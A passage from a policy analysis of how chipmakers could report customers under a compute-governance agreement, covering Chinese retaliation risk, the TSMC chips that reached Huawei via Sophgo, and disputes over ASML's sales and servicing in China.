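China did not punish any of these companies for reporting on its customers. The timing suggests that China was usually responding to other governments and chose companies it could hurt. It might therefore punish a chipmaker for a reporting law the company had opposed. The evidence on whether China punishes reporting itself is mixed. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix gave the US government some data in 2021, and China did not publicly punish them. But in October 2025 China put TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, on its "unreliable entity list" and forbade people in China to give it data. A year earlier, TechInsights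 had found a TSMC-made part in a Huawei AI processor.

China has also retaliated against firms that inspect and certify products. In August 2026 it put American testing companies on a sanctions list and suspended some factory inspections by American certification bodies, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). China was responding to American restrictions on Chinese laboratories, drones and other products, and to the listing on 31 July of more than 40 Chinese organisations over forced labour. An American auditor who checked chip sales for a compute agreement would be an easy target in a similar dispute.

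China is also using its lists more often. It put 67 organisations on the unreliable entity list in 2025, up from three in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis. Debevoise still describes such measures as relatively rare, which is fair given how many foreign companies do business in China.

### Controls on materials

A chipmaker with no factories or customers in China may still need Chinese materials. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in products such as strong magnets and lasers. In October it added five more and extended the controls to some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States controls chips made abroad with American technology. Buyers making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or the machines that make them, would have needed case-by-case approval.

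China paused the October controls for a year after the meeting in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It never paused the licences it introduced in April, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out.

These licences give China information as well as leverage. In 2025 foreign buyers complained that the commerce ministry wanted production details and customer lists before approving shipments. China asks foreign companies for the kind of information that its own companies may not be free to give to foreign authorities. Its negotiators might therefore find it hard to object to such requests in principle, though they could object to which authority is making them.

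China can also aim these controls at particular companies. In February 2026 it put 20 Japanese organisations, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on a watch list because it could not verify who would use the goods they bought. It could do the same to a chipmaker that filed reports, without restricting the rest of the industry in the chipmaker's country.

### How exposure differs between companies

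| Company | What China could target | What might hold China back |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Memory plants in Wuxi and Dalian, sales of ordinary memory | Chinese phone and computer makers need the memory |
| Samsung | Flash-memory plant in Xi'an, sales of ordinary memory | The same |
| TSMC | Older-generation plants in Nanjing and Shanghai | Chinese designers have few alternatives for advanced phone chips |
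| ASML | Sales of machines, service staff, supplies of rare earths | Chinese fabs have no equal substitute for its immersion machines |

SK Hynix and Samsung have the most factory production at risk. Estimates in recent years have put the share of SK Hynix's ordinary working memory made in Wuxi at 30 to 40 percent, and Samsung has made a similar share of its flash memory in Xi'an. If China blocked exports from these plants, as it did with Nexperia, computer makers around the world would run short of memory. The companies can't quickly move production elsewhere, and they also need American permission to bring equipment into the plants. But the plants employ thousands of people and supply Chinese manufacturers, so closing them would hurt China too.

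TSMC could survive the loss of its Chinese plants, which made about 2 percent of its profits in 2025, but the risk of losing them could still affect what it reports. In the earlier example, a foundry was deciding whether to report an order worth $250 million in profit, with a $1 billion penalty if it was caught hiding the order. Suppose the buyer is Chinese, and reporting the order carries a 5 percent chance that China will close the foundry's Chinese plants for a year. If those plants earn $1.25 billion a year, as TSMC's do, this risk adds $62.5 million to the average cost of reporting. The chance of detection would then have to be above 31 percent, instead of 25 percent, for reporting to be the better choice. If China closed the plants for four years, it would have to be above 50 percent.

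It is also unclear how the decrees would apply to TSMC, since they threaten "foreign" companies and Beijing considers Taiwan part of China. This ambiguity may not protect TSMC much, because China can penalise Taiwanese companies in other ways. In July 2025, for example, it put eight Taiwanese organisations, mostly in aerospace and defence, on its export control list.

ASML makes no lithography machines in China, so China can't seize its production. China could tell Chinese fabs to buy fewer ASML machines, but this would mostly hurt the fabs while they depend on ASML. China could also delay exports of the rare earths in the magnets and lasers that ASML's suppliers use, which would also affect TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix.

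ASML's service engineers in China are more vulnerable to retaliation than its machines. They work inside customers' fabs, so they often know where a machine is and whether anyone has moved it. An engineer who passed this information to a foreign government could break Chinese laws on data or espionage. Mayer Brown's *China Expands Its Playbook* (2026) warns that executives, compliance staff and outside advisers could face bans on leaving China or criminal charges. A company could reduce the risk by preparing its reports entirely outside China, but the reports would then lack information that only the engineers have.

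### The warning of November 2026

The latest US chip rule, announced on 16 November 2026, gave China a new reason to retaliate. It covers rented computing power as well as exports. The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). China often uses "long-arm jurisdiction" for the kind of conduct that Decree 835 covers, but the remark was not a formal decision under the decree.

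The rule took effect on 19 November anyway, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same week. On 24 November, in a concession, China extended until 27 January 2027 the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These metals are used in chips and weapons. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) saw the extension as a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". The ban on sales to the American military remained in force.

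China had behaved very differently two years earlier. It announced the ban on those metals on 3 December 2024, one day after the United States tightened its chip controls. The main difference in 2026 was probably the trade truce, which both governments wanted to keep. For chipmakers, the risk of retaliation therefore depends heavily on relations between Washington and Beijing, which they can't control and can hardly predict.

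China's pauses on rare earths and on the other metals both run out in January 2027, so it could put pressure on chipmakers then without writing new rules. On 30 November, American agencies warned companies about six State Council decrees, some of which affect supply chains and chip-design intellectual property. China rejected the warning the next day, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026).

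### American rules and a treaty without China

The legal risk is greatest when a company reports on Chinese customers only because American law requires it. A sale from Taiwan to a Chinese-owned company may have little connection to the United States apart from the American technology used to make the chip. The United States also uses the information to restrict sales to China, so the report looks like help with those restrictions. The foundries' quarterly reports to BIS reduce this risk by leaving out designers based in China, although the vetting forms still cover Chinese owners and partners.

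A treaty among other countries would give companies a better defence. TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix would report under their home laws on goods they had made and sold themselves, and the same reports would cover every customer. China would find it harder to argue that these laws reached too far. It could still object if the reports contained data from Wuxi or Nanjing, or if the treaty punished countries that did not join.

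The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a presumption against selling chips to non-members. If China stayed out, it could call this a discriminatory restriction under Article 14 of Decree 834 and act against the treaty body, its member states and the companies that refused sales. A treaty that only counted chips would give China a weaker case and fewer reasons to pursue it.

Governments could spread the risk of retaliation by requiring the same reports from all chipmakers. China would then have to punish either nearly every foreign supplier of advanced chips or only a few. It would probably pick those it could most easily replace, as it did with Micron. Member governments could promise to compensate a company that was singled out, or at least to keep its rivals from taking its customers. The second promise would be hard to keep. In 2023 the United States reportedly asked South Korea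 to discourage its memory makers from replacing Micron's sales in China.

### What Chinese consent would change

If China joined the agreement, most of the legal conflict could disappear. Article 4 of Decree 835 provides for settling overlapping claims of jurisdiction by treaty, and the 2021 rules on blocking orders exempt measures provided for in treaties China has joined. Reed Smith reports that even when the commerce ministry blocked the oil sanctions, it stated that the order did not affect China's international obligations.

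China has accepted similar arrangements before. Its chemical companies report to the government under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and international inspectors have visited their plants hundreds of times. In a closer parallel, China prevented an American regulator for more than a decade from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly because the auditors' files might contain state secrets. About 200 companies then faced expulsion from American stock exchanges. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022. American inspectors read the files in Hong Kong, and by December the regulator confirmed that it had full access.

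The auditors no longer had to choose between two countries' laws, because Chinese officials had approved the inspections. But China agreed only when its own companies had something important to lose. In a compute agreement, continued access to foreign chips and machines might also persuade China to agree.

Even if China signed an agreement, companies would want a Chinese regulation that listed the data they could report and protected them from the country's data, espionage and supply-chain laws. China's constitution doesn't settle whether a treaty overrides ordinary law, so without that regulation a local official could treat a question about a warehouse in Shenzhen as illegal information gathering. The exemption procedure in Decree 835 would be a poor substitute, since foreign parent companies can't apply and each application could take months.

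The treaty would also have to limit what governments did with the reports. If TSMC reported a Chinese buyer to the treaty body and the US government then added that buyer to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods, China could reasonably say that TSMC had helped enforce American export controls. Members could agree to use the data only to check compliance, but American officials would find it hard to ignore what they had learned. China might therefore insist that the treaty body keep buyers' names confidential unless it found a violation.

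China's membership in the treaty also would not cover American demands that went beyond it. If BIS asked SK Hynix for more than the treaty required, the company would face the same legal conflict it faces now. Chinese consent would fully protect a company only if the United States dropped its separate reporting rules or China agreed to tolerate them.

Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, after the talks in Shenzhen, Trump said the two leaders had agreed that AI needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account stressed keeping AI under human control. Neither statement mentioned counting chips or letting companies report on their customers. The two governments are willing to discuss AI, but a chipmaker could not use these talks as a defence in a Chinese court.

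China might also join the agreement and later leave. By then, a company would have filed years of reports on Chinese buyers, and Chinese officials could treat them as help to a foreign power. To protect the company, the treaty and the Chinese regulation would both have to state that reports filed during China's membership remain lawful after it ends. Even then, China could punish the company by other means, such as a security review or a competition case. SK Hynix can't move its Wuxi plant out of China's reach, so it would have to consider this risk before filing its first report.

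## TSMC and the chips that reached Huawei

In October 2024 TSMC reported one of its customers to the US and Taiwanese governments. The customer, later identified as the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, had ordered chips that matched a part inside an AI processor from Huawei, which TSMC is not allowed to supply. The case shows what a foundry can notice about a dishonest customer and how it acts after finding a problem.

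### From Huawei's orders to Sophgo's

Until 2020 TSMC made chips for Huawei's Ascend AI processors. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019 and in 2020 extended the restrictions to chips made abroad with American technology. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei nevertheless released a new processor, the Ascend 910B, in 2022.

Sophgo was under no such ban, and in 2023 and 2024 it ordered the chips in its own name, as if they were its own products. Taiwan's economy ministry called the buyer "an old client" whose dealings with TSMC began before the 2020 deadline, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor* (Freifeld and Potkin, 2024) reports that Sophgo's co-founder Micree Zhan also co-founded Bitmain, which makes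 machines for mining cryptocurrency.

In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Laboratories can often identify a die's manufacturer because each foundry's process leaves its own pattern of dimensions and materials. But a die carries no record of who bought it, and this one could in principle have come from stock that Huawei bought before the ban. It was linked to Sophgo because it matched Sophgo's orders.

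### How TSMC disclosed the problem

TSMC discovered on 11 October that a customer's chips had ended up with Huawei, a Taiwanese official told AFP. It stopped shipments to the customer and notified the Taiwanese and US governments. Freifeld and Potkin's source said TSMC acted after it learned of TechInsights' finding. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, gives an account more favorable to TSMC, in which the company received a questionable order and raised it with the customer and the US Commerce Department. Both accounts could be true if Sophgo placed another order at about that time.

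TSMC was less open in public. On 18 October, after a news report that the US Commerce Department was looking into its work for Huawei, the company said it would act "if we have any reason to believe there are potential issues" (Fortune, 2024). It had stopped the shipments a week earlier. Its notice to Washington became public on 22 October (SiliconANGLE, *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip*, 2024).

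Taiwan's economy ministry said on 24 October that TSMC had privately told it about the incident but had not named the customer. Reporters had the name within days. TSMC had been just as protective of its customers in 2021, but this time it suspected the customer of breaking the law.

TSMC disclosed the problem before the story was public, and calls the disclosure proactive. But if TechInsights' finding prompted it, TSMC was reporting something that an outside laboratory already knew and might publish. The disclosure would then be fairly good evidence that TSMC will report a problem once someone else has found it, but much weaker evidence that it would report one nobody else was likely to find.

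### How many chips

In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, valued the wafers TSMC produced for Sophgo at roughly $500 million, citing the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reports that Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of the matching design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. PhoneArena's *Huawei’s chip workaround could cost Apple’s chipmaker over $1 billion* also gives a lower figure of more than two million. TSMC has not published a count.

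The value of the orders is consistent with both estimates. At an assumed price of $10,000 a wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. Three million chips would then mean 60 working chips per wafer and two million would mean 40, and both numbers are believable for a large AI chip.

These are also counts of dies, not finished processors. Huawei's 910B processor uses one of these dies, and its later 910C uses two. Three million dies could therefore make three million 910Bs or 1.5 million 910Cs, before any losses in packaging.

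The orders were large for Sophgo but made up only about 0.3 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2023 and 2024. The 50,000 wafers would be less than 0.4 percent of what TSMC shipped in 2024 alone, far too few to stand out in its total output.

### What is known and what is alleged

| Claim | Basis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC made a die found in the Ascend 910B | TechInsights' analysis | Huawei says it has produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules |
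| Sophgo ordered a matching chip | Unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters | Sophgo says it obeyed all laws |
| Sophgo passed the chips to Huawei | The match, and statements by US legislators | Sophgo denies ever doing business with Huawei |
| TSMC knew the chips were for Huawei | No public evidence | TSMC says it obeys the law |

Huawei's statement would still be literally true if Sophgo had placed every order. Sophgo gave TSMC a detailed report meant to prove it had no connection to Huawei. The US government evidently did not believe this, and put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

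The Commerce Department has not publicly accused TSMC of knowingly supplying Huawei. A person quoted by the Financial Times in October 2024 said there was no suggestion of a wilful breach.

Even a fine would not show that TSMC knew, because American export law generally allows civil penalties for unintentional violations, while a criminal conviction requires wilful conduct. Some of the restrictions apply only to a seller with "knowledge" of the buyer or the end use, but the regulations define the word broadly. A company counts as knowing a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and officials can infer that awareness if the company ignored evidence it had. The warning signs in Sophgo's orders could therefore be evidence that TSMC had "knowledge" in the legal sense.

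### The investigation and the possible fine

In April 2025 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that the penalty could be $1 billion or more. The regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so the maximum for $500 million of wafers would be about $1 billion. Commerce usually begins by sending a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. Neither Commerce nor TSMC appears to have announced such a letter.

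By December 2025 Moolenaar was praising Commerce for "holding TSMC accountable" for nearly three million chips (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). But in August 2026 he still described the $1 billion penalty as "potential", and no fine seems to have followed since. In a November statement on another case, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said they don't typically comment on ongoing investigations, so their silence on TSMC could mean that the case is still active, that officials are negotiating a private settlement, or that they have quietly dropped it.

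Diplomacy may have slowed the investigation. In spring 2025 the United States and Taiwan were negotiating over tariffs, and TSMC had just promised to invest another $100 billion in American plants. Nobody has shown that either affected the case. A general reluctance to fine companies is a less likely explanation, because the two departments say that export-control penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration.

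Earlier settlements were far below the legal maximum. Seagate, which makes disk drives, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for more than $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, or about 27 percent of their value. The German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for $72 million of sales, or 50 percent (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). At those rates, TSMC would pay between about $135 million and $250 million.

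TSMC's operating margin in 2023 and 2024 was around 45 percent, so orders worth $500 million would have brought in about $225 million in profit. A fine at Seagate's rate would leave TSMC better off than refusing the orders would have. There is no sign that TSMC made this calculation, but a less scrupulous foundry could. Only a fine close to the maximum would clearly deter such a foundry.

### The warning signs

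Several facts about Sophgo and its orders were available to TSMC, though each had an innocent explanation:

| What TSMC could have noticed | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Sophgo had its headquarters in China | So did many lawful customers |
| The chip was designed for AI | Sophgo's affiliate Bitmain wanted to compete with Nvidia and AMD |
| Taiwanese prosecutors raided Bitmain's local operations in 2021 | The case was about illegal recruitment and research, not exports |
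| The orders were worth hundreds of millions of dollars | A company entering the AI market needs many chips |
| The chip closely resembled one TSMC had made for Huawei | Different designers can arrive at similar layouts |

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo's chip closely resembled Huawei's original Ascend 910, which TSMC had also made. This resemblance is the hardest fact to explain away, because TSMC presumably still had Huawei's old design files and could have compared them with Sophgo's design.

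But that comparison may have been unlikely, because TSMC limits access to customer data and the engineers who prepared Sophgo's chip for production may never have seen Huawei's. A foundry could use software to compare each new design with those of restricted companies and alert a small compliance team to close matches, without showing either design to the engineers. Customers would have to agree to this analysis in their contracts.

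TSMC could not see where the dies went after delivery. Moolenaar's letter suggests that TSMC shipped them unpackaged, so it would not have seen another company join them to memory. If Sophgo had an arrangement with Huawei, it had strong reason to keep the arrangement out of its company records. Sophgo's statements to TSMC about the chip's performance are not public, so it is unclear whether TSMC believed a lie or overlooked something Sophgo had told it.

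### What a report would have contained

Suppose TSMC had been required in 2023 to report every designer of advanced chips, using the same fields as the foundries' current reports to BIS. It would have reported Sophgo's name and address, a product name Sophgo had chosen, the quantity sold and a completed vetting form. If Heim's estimate is right, the quantity would have averaged more than 400,000 chips a quarter. All of these entries could have been accurate, but none would have mentioned Huawei.

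An honest foundry can repeat false information that a customer gave about itself, and an auditor who checked TSMC's report against its books would have found nothing wrong. The report would still have given an authority a lead. The authority could have asked Sophgo who was buying 400,000 AI chips a quarter, then visited some of those buyers. It could also have checked whether Sophgo was buying memory, since a designer that buys processors without memory is probably not building accelerators itself.

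The reports that BIS introduced in January 2025 would not have revealed any of this, because they cover neither Chinese designers nor a front company in a country such as Malaysia. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS asking for every quarterly report the foundries had filed since May 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She feared that foundries might again be supplying unvetted intermediaries in third countries, but the reports would contain little about them.

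Her request also matters for confidentiality. American law requires Commerce to give information it obtains under the export regulations to the senior members of the relevant committees when they ask for it. A foundry that reports to BIS therefore can't assume that only BIS will read the report.

### What laboratory analysis can and cannot do

TechInsights examined the product rather than the paperwork, and so found what TSMC's customer checks had missed. A treaty body could do the same systematically by buying AI hardware on the open market, having a laboratory identify who made each die, and asking that foundry which customer had ordered it. Solving the Sophgo case required both the die, which the laboratory had, and the order records, which the foundry had.

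This works only if someone can obtain the hardware. Huawei sold the Ascend 910B to other companies, but a developer that kept its processors in its own guarded data centres might never let one leave. Examining a single processor also doesn't show how many others exist.

The method is also slow. Sophgo's orders began in 2023 and TechInsights made its discovery in the autumn of 2024, by which time TSMC had probably delivered most of the chips. Stopping the shipments did not recover the chips already delivered. A laboratory also needs protection from retaliation, as China's later sanctions on TechInsights show.

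### TSMC's defence and its critics

TSMC's main defence is that a foundry knows little about who ends up with its chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* adds that a foundry cannot tell who originally developed a design it is given. TSMC also stresses that it came forward itself and has cooperated since.

Heim argued that because the chip was designed for AI, TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, especially given the risk of diversion. TSMC knew where Sophgo was based, so this criticism applies whether or not it could have known about Huawei. If the chip's performance was above the American limits, TSMC needed a licence even if Sophgo had planned to keep every chip.

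The dispute depends on how well TSMC could judge the chip's performance. TSMC maintains that foundries may be unable to verify it independently. Yet The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that, until November 2026, TSMC could check the computing power of certain Chinese designs to decide whether they fell under the controls. It is unclear whether TSMC measured this itself or used its customers' figures. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) says fabs are no longer allowed to rely on those figures. Heim's criticism is hard to answer if TSMC could measure performance, but if it had only Sophgo's word, much of the blame belongs to the rules that allowed this.

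Congress has mostly blamed the rules. When the story broke, Moolenaar called it a "catastrophic failure of US export control policy" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2024). In his 2026 letter, he wrote that Chinese companies could "simply lie" to chipmakers about a chip's specifications and final user. He added that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC has followed the foundry rule since it took effect, and that the company has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

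TSMC's checks have since become much stricter. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered it to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below to China, although a source told Reuters that some Chinese AI designers still had access to that process two years later. After the November 2026 rule, TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a licence. Its guidance also calls for closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia.

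TSMC can investigate its customers much more thoroughly when the law gives it a reason to. But a check on Sophgo's owners would probably have led to Bitmain, not Huawei. The new rule would have stopped Sophgo's order anyway, because it presumes that an advanced chip for a Chinese designer needs a licence. A compute agreement that included China could not presume the same about every Chinese customer, so it would need a way to find out where the chips went.

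## ASML's record on sales to China

ASML knows more about its machines after a sale than TSMC knows about its chips. It sells only a few hundred machines a year, and its engineers continue to service many of them. Two journalists have claimed that ASML offered to watch China for the US government, which ASML denies.

### The alleged offer to be Washington's "eyes and ears"

Diederik Baazil and Cagan Koc, who covered ASML for Bloomberg, claim in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world", 2025) that ASML sold more DUV machines to China in 2023 than an informal understanding allowed. They write that ASML then offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears" in China.

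ASML rejected both claims in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), issued on 20 November. It called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". It said the same of any claim that it "would or did consciously and willingly break any agreement" with the Dutch, American or any other government. ASML had already told the authors in writing that statements in the book were highly inaccurate and damaging.

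Neither side has made much evidence public. Baazil and Koc spoke to more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved, mostly on condition of anonymity. They write that their important revelations always rest on several sources from more than one side, but readers can't check this. ASML did not cooperate with the book, and its statement includes no sales figures or account of its talks with American officials. The denial also doesn't settle what the understanding required, since a company can exceed a vague limit without "consciously" breaking it.

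Sanne van der Lugt, a China expert at the Leiden Asia Center, has questioned Koc's sources, writing in *ASML deserved better* (2025) that he once told her the US government had deliberately leaked the information behind some of his ASML stories. This is her account of a private conversation, and leaked information can be true. But an American official who wanted tighter controls would have had a motive to make ASML look unreliable.

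An earlier report in The Japan Times (January 2024) supports part of the book's account. It described a secret 2023 deal between the US and Dutch governments, under which ASML was supposed to give customers outside China priority for its immersion DUV machines until new export restrictions took effect. These machines print finer patterns by placing a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Demand elsewhere was weak, so ASML turned to China, and the Dutch government permitted more shipments. If the report is right, the US dispute over the extra sales was partly with the Dutch government.

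Figures from a US congressional committee show how quickly China's share of ASML's sales grew:

| China's share of ASML's machines sold | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography (no water layer) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The figures confirm the surge, but they can't show that ASML broke a limit, because nobody has published the limit. *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, says the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly reached an informal agreement in January 2023. The agreement's precise terms are still secret. A compute agreement would need written limits, because without them even a complete count of machines would not show whether ASML had complied.

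If ASML did make the offer, it must have thought its knowledge of Chinese fabs was valuable to the US government, perhaps enough to protect its sales. If it didn't, it still had good reason to deny the claim so bluntly, because Chinese customers might not want a suspected informant's engineers in their plants.

### What ASML told Congress

There is firmer evidence that ASML has given American politicians information about its customers. For its report *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which Moolenaar chairs, asked five toolmakers (ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research) for data on their business in China from 2022 to early 2025. All five cooperated.

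The committee's October 2025 report names five Chinese companies under American restrictions, including SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, that were among every toolmaker's 30 largest customers in China. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese companies already under such restrictions, compared with $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron and $786 million for the three American companies combined.

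ASML therefore gave a foreign legislature the kind of customer information that TSMC and Samsung had refused to give the US Commerce Department in 2021. It may have cooperated partly because Congress could have compelled its American subsidiaries to answer or tightened the export rules. The committee assumed that the companies' data were accurate, so its report is evidence that ASML will answer questions, but not that its answers are complete.

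The committee also recommended that toolmakers sell only to final users, regularly notify BIS of their exports and fit machines with location tracking. These measures would openly and legally require much of what an "eyes and ears" arrangement might have provided to the US government.

### Shipments cancelled before January 2024

In late 2023, ASML gave up some sales to China that it was still allowed to make. Black's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports* summarises a Bloomberg report that ASML had licences to export three advanced DUV machines to China until Dutch restrictions took effect in January 2024. A few weeks before that date, American officials asked ASML to cancel shipments, and it did. The number of cancelled orders is unclear, and "three machines" may refer to three models rather than three individual machines.

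ASML gave a different public account in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), issued on 1 January. The company said that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. It said this affected "a small number" of Chinese customers and did not mention an American request to cancel orders. DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government had acted under American pressure.

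Both accounts can be true. American officials may have approached ASML first and then asked the Dutch government to make the cancellations official. ASML would have had reason to welcome that, because it could then tell customers it had lost its licence instead of admitting it had agreed to a foreign government's request.

The episode is weak evidence of how ASML would respond to a costly request. The machines sold for €80 million to €90 million each, so even three would have brought in at most €270 million, about 1 percent of ASML's sales in 2023. The restrictions would have stopped further shipments within weeks anyway.

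### The dispute over an EUV machine

In 2026 American officials made the much more serious allegation that an EUV machine might have reached China. TechSpot, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, describes meetings at which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked ASML's leaders whether this could have happened. The Dutch government has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019. Baazil and Koc write that American officials warned the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, about an order from SMIC in July 2019 and threatened to cut off the lasers that an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego if the Netherlands allowed the export.

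After meeting Lutnick in April, ASML circulated a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". According to the document, customers worldwide were using 314 EUV machines and had retired another 26, and none of the 340 was in China. ASML added that it could automatically detect a lost connection or abnormal behaviour anywhere in its fleet, and that customers could not move a machine without the company's help.

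The dispute became public in June. Senior American officials, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped specialised transport equipment and other components for EUV machines to Chinese customers. They refused to show any records, saying the information was too sensitive. They did not say they had proof of a complete machine operating in China, or explain why they had taken no public enforcement action. Gore-Langton notes that the United States had raised similar suspicions before without producing evidence.

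*ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* reports that ASML also denied the narrower allegation, telling Reuters it had never shipped to China "any component, module or equipment specially designed" for an EUV machine. The Dutch foreign ministry said it enforced its licensing rules very strictly and stepped in where necessary.

In July The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that ASML had repeatedly asked for the evidence and received none. People briefed on Lutnick's claim called it "unverified" but "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that anyone had shipped a whole machine to China, but some thought related components might have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other companies. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, said that his government was not investigating but would if there was something to investigate.

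### What evidence could settle it

The United States could settle the matter with a photograph of a serial number in a Chinese fab, or with shipping papers for a part that fits only EUV machines. ASML has the harder task of accounting for every machine.

Inspectors could visit all 340 machines. Each weighs about 180 tonnes, and they stand in the plants of a handful of companies, with more than a hundred of them in Taiwan. A small random sample would be of little use, because if one machine was missing, inspectors who checked 34 would have only a 10 percent chance of discovering it. They would do better to start with the 26 retired machines, since nobody would expect those to be online or producing chips. If an owner had taken one apart, the inspectors would have to trace its main parts.

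They would also have to check that ASML had built only 340 machines. The German company Zeiss is ASML's sole supplier of mirrors and other critical optics, so its delivery records should show roughly how many machines ASML could have completed, after allowing for spares. Two companies in different countries would then have to falsify their records to hide the true total.

Inspectors could not check the claim about components by counting machines, even if their count were perfect. An EUV machine contains more than 100,000 parts from hundreds of suppliers, some of which have other customers. Inspectors would have to compare customs declarations with ASML's stocks of spare parts, then do the same for the most important suppliers. They would also need to agree on definitions. An American official might count a lifting frame that fits both EUV and DUV machines as EUV equipment, while ASML might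 not consider it "specially designed" for EUV.

The two sides might also be describing different machines. The Economist cites a Reuters report that former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in China in early 2025 and began testing it in a Shenzhen laboratory. The prototype had not yet made a working chip. If American intelligence had detected the prototype or orders for its parts, officials could have had real evidence of EUV equipment in China, and ASML's list could still have been correct.

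The Dutch government could examine American intelligence in secret and then search ASML's records. If the United States wouldn't share the evidence with the Dutch government, it probably wouldn't share it with a treaty body that had Chinese members. Such a body could still offer inspections at a member's request. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows one member to demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

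### What servicing records can prove

ASML is well placed to know where its EUV machines are, because they need constant maintenance, connect to the company online and use parts that its engineers install. If a machine in Taiwan went offline, ASML could send someone to inspect it. Baazil and Koc also report that ASML employees told Dutch officials the company could stop machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. ASML therefore appears to have discussed its control over a customer's machines with its home government, at least to prepare for a war.

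But the connection records come from ASML's own systems. An authority that suspected ASML of lying would want to compare them with the customer's production records and with records of engineers' travel and spare parts deliveries, because all of these would be much harder to falsify together than a single list of locations.

ASML knows less about where its DUV machines are. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that they need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides in China. If an engineer reads a machine's serial number in Shanghai in January and again in July, ASML knows the machine was there on both dates. It could have been elsewhere in between, although moving and recalibrating it would be expensive.

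Servicing records also don't necessarily show which chips a machine prints. They may show how many wafers have passed through it, but ASML would probably need the fab's settings for each layer to tell AI processors from other chips, and chipmakers guard those settings closely.

A ban on servicing would take away much of this information. In April 2024, *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024) reported that the U.S. government wanted to end the maintenance of some machines already in China. The American Enterprise Institute recommends restricting service on DUV machines that can make advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would cut off service, spare parts and software support. Without service, the machines would eventually wear down, but ASML would no longer know where they were or how much their owners used them. A compute agreement that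 relied on ASML's reports would have to let the company's engineers keep visiting.

### Sales to buyers with military links

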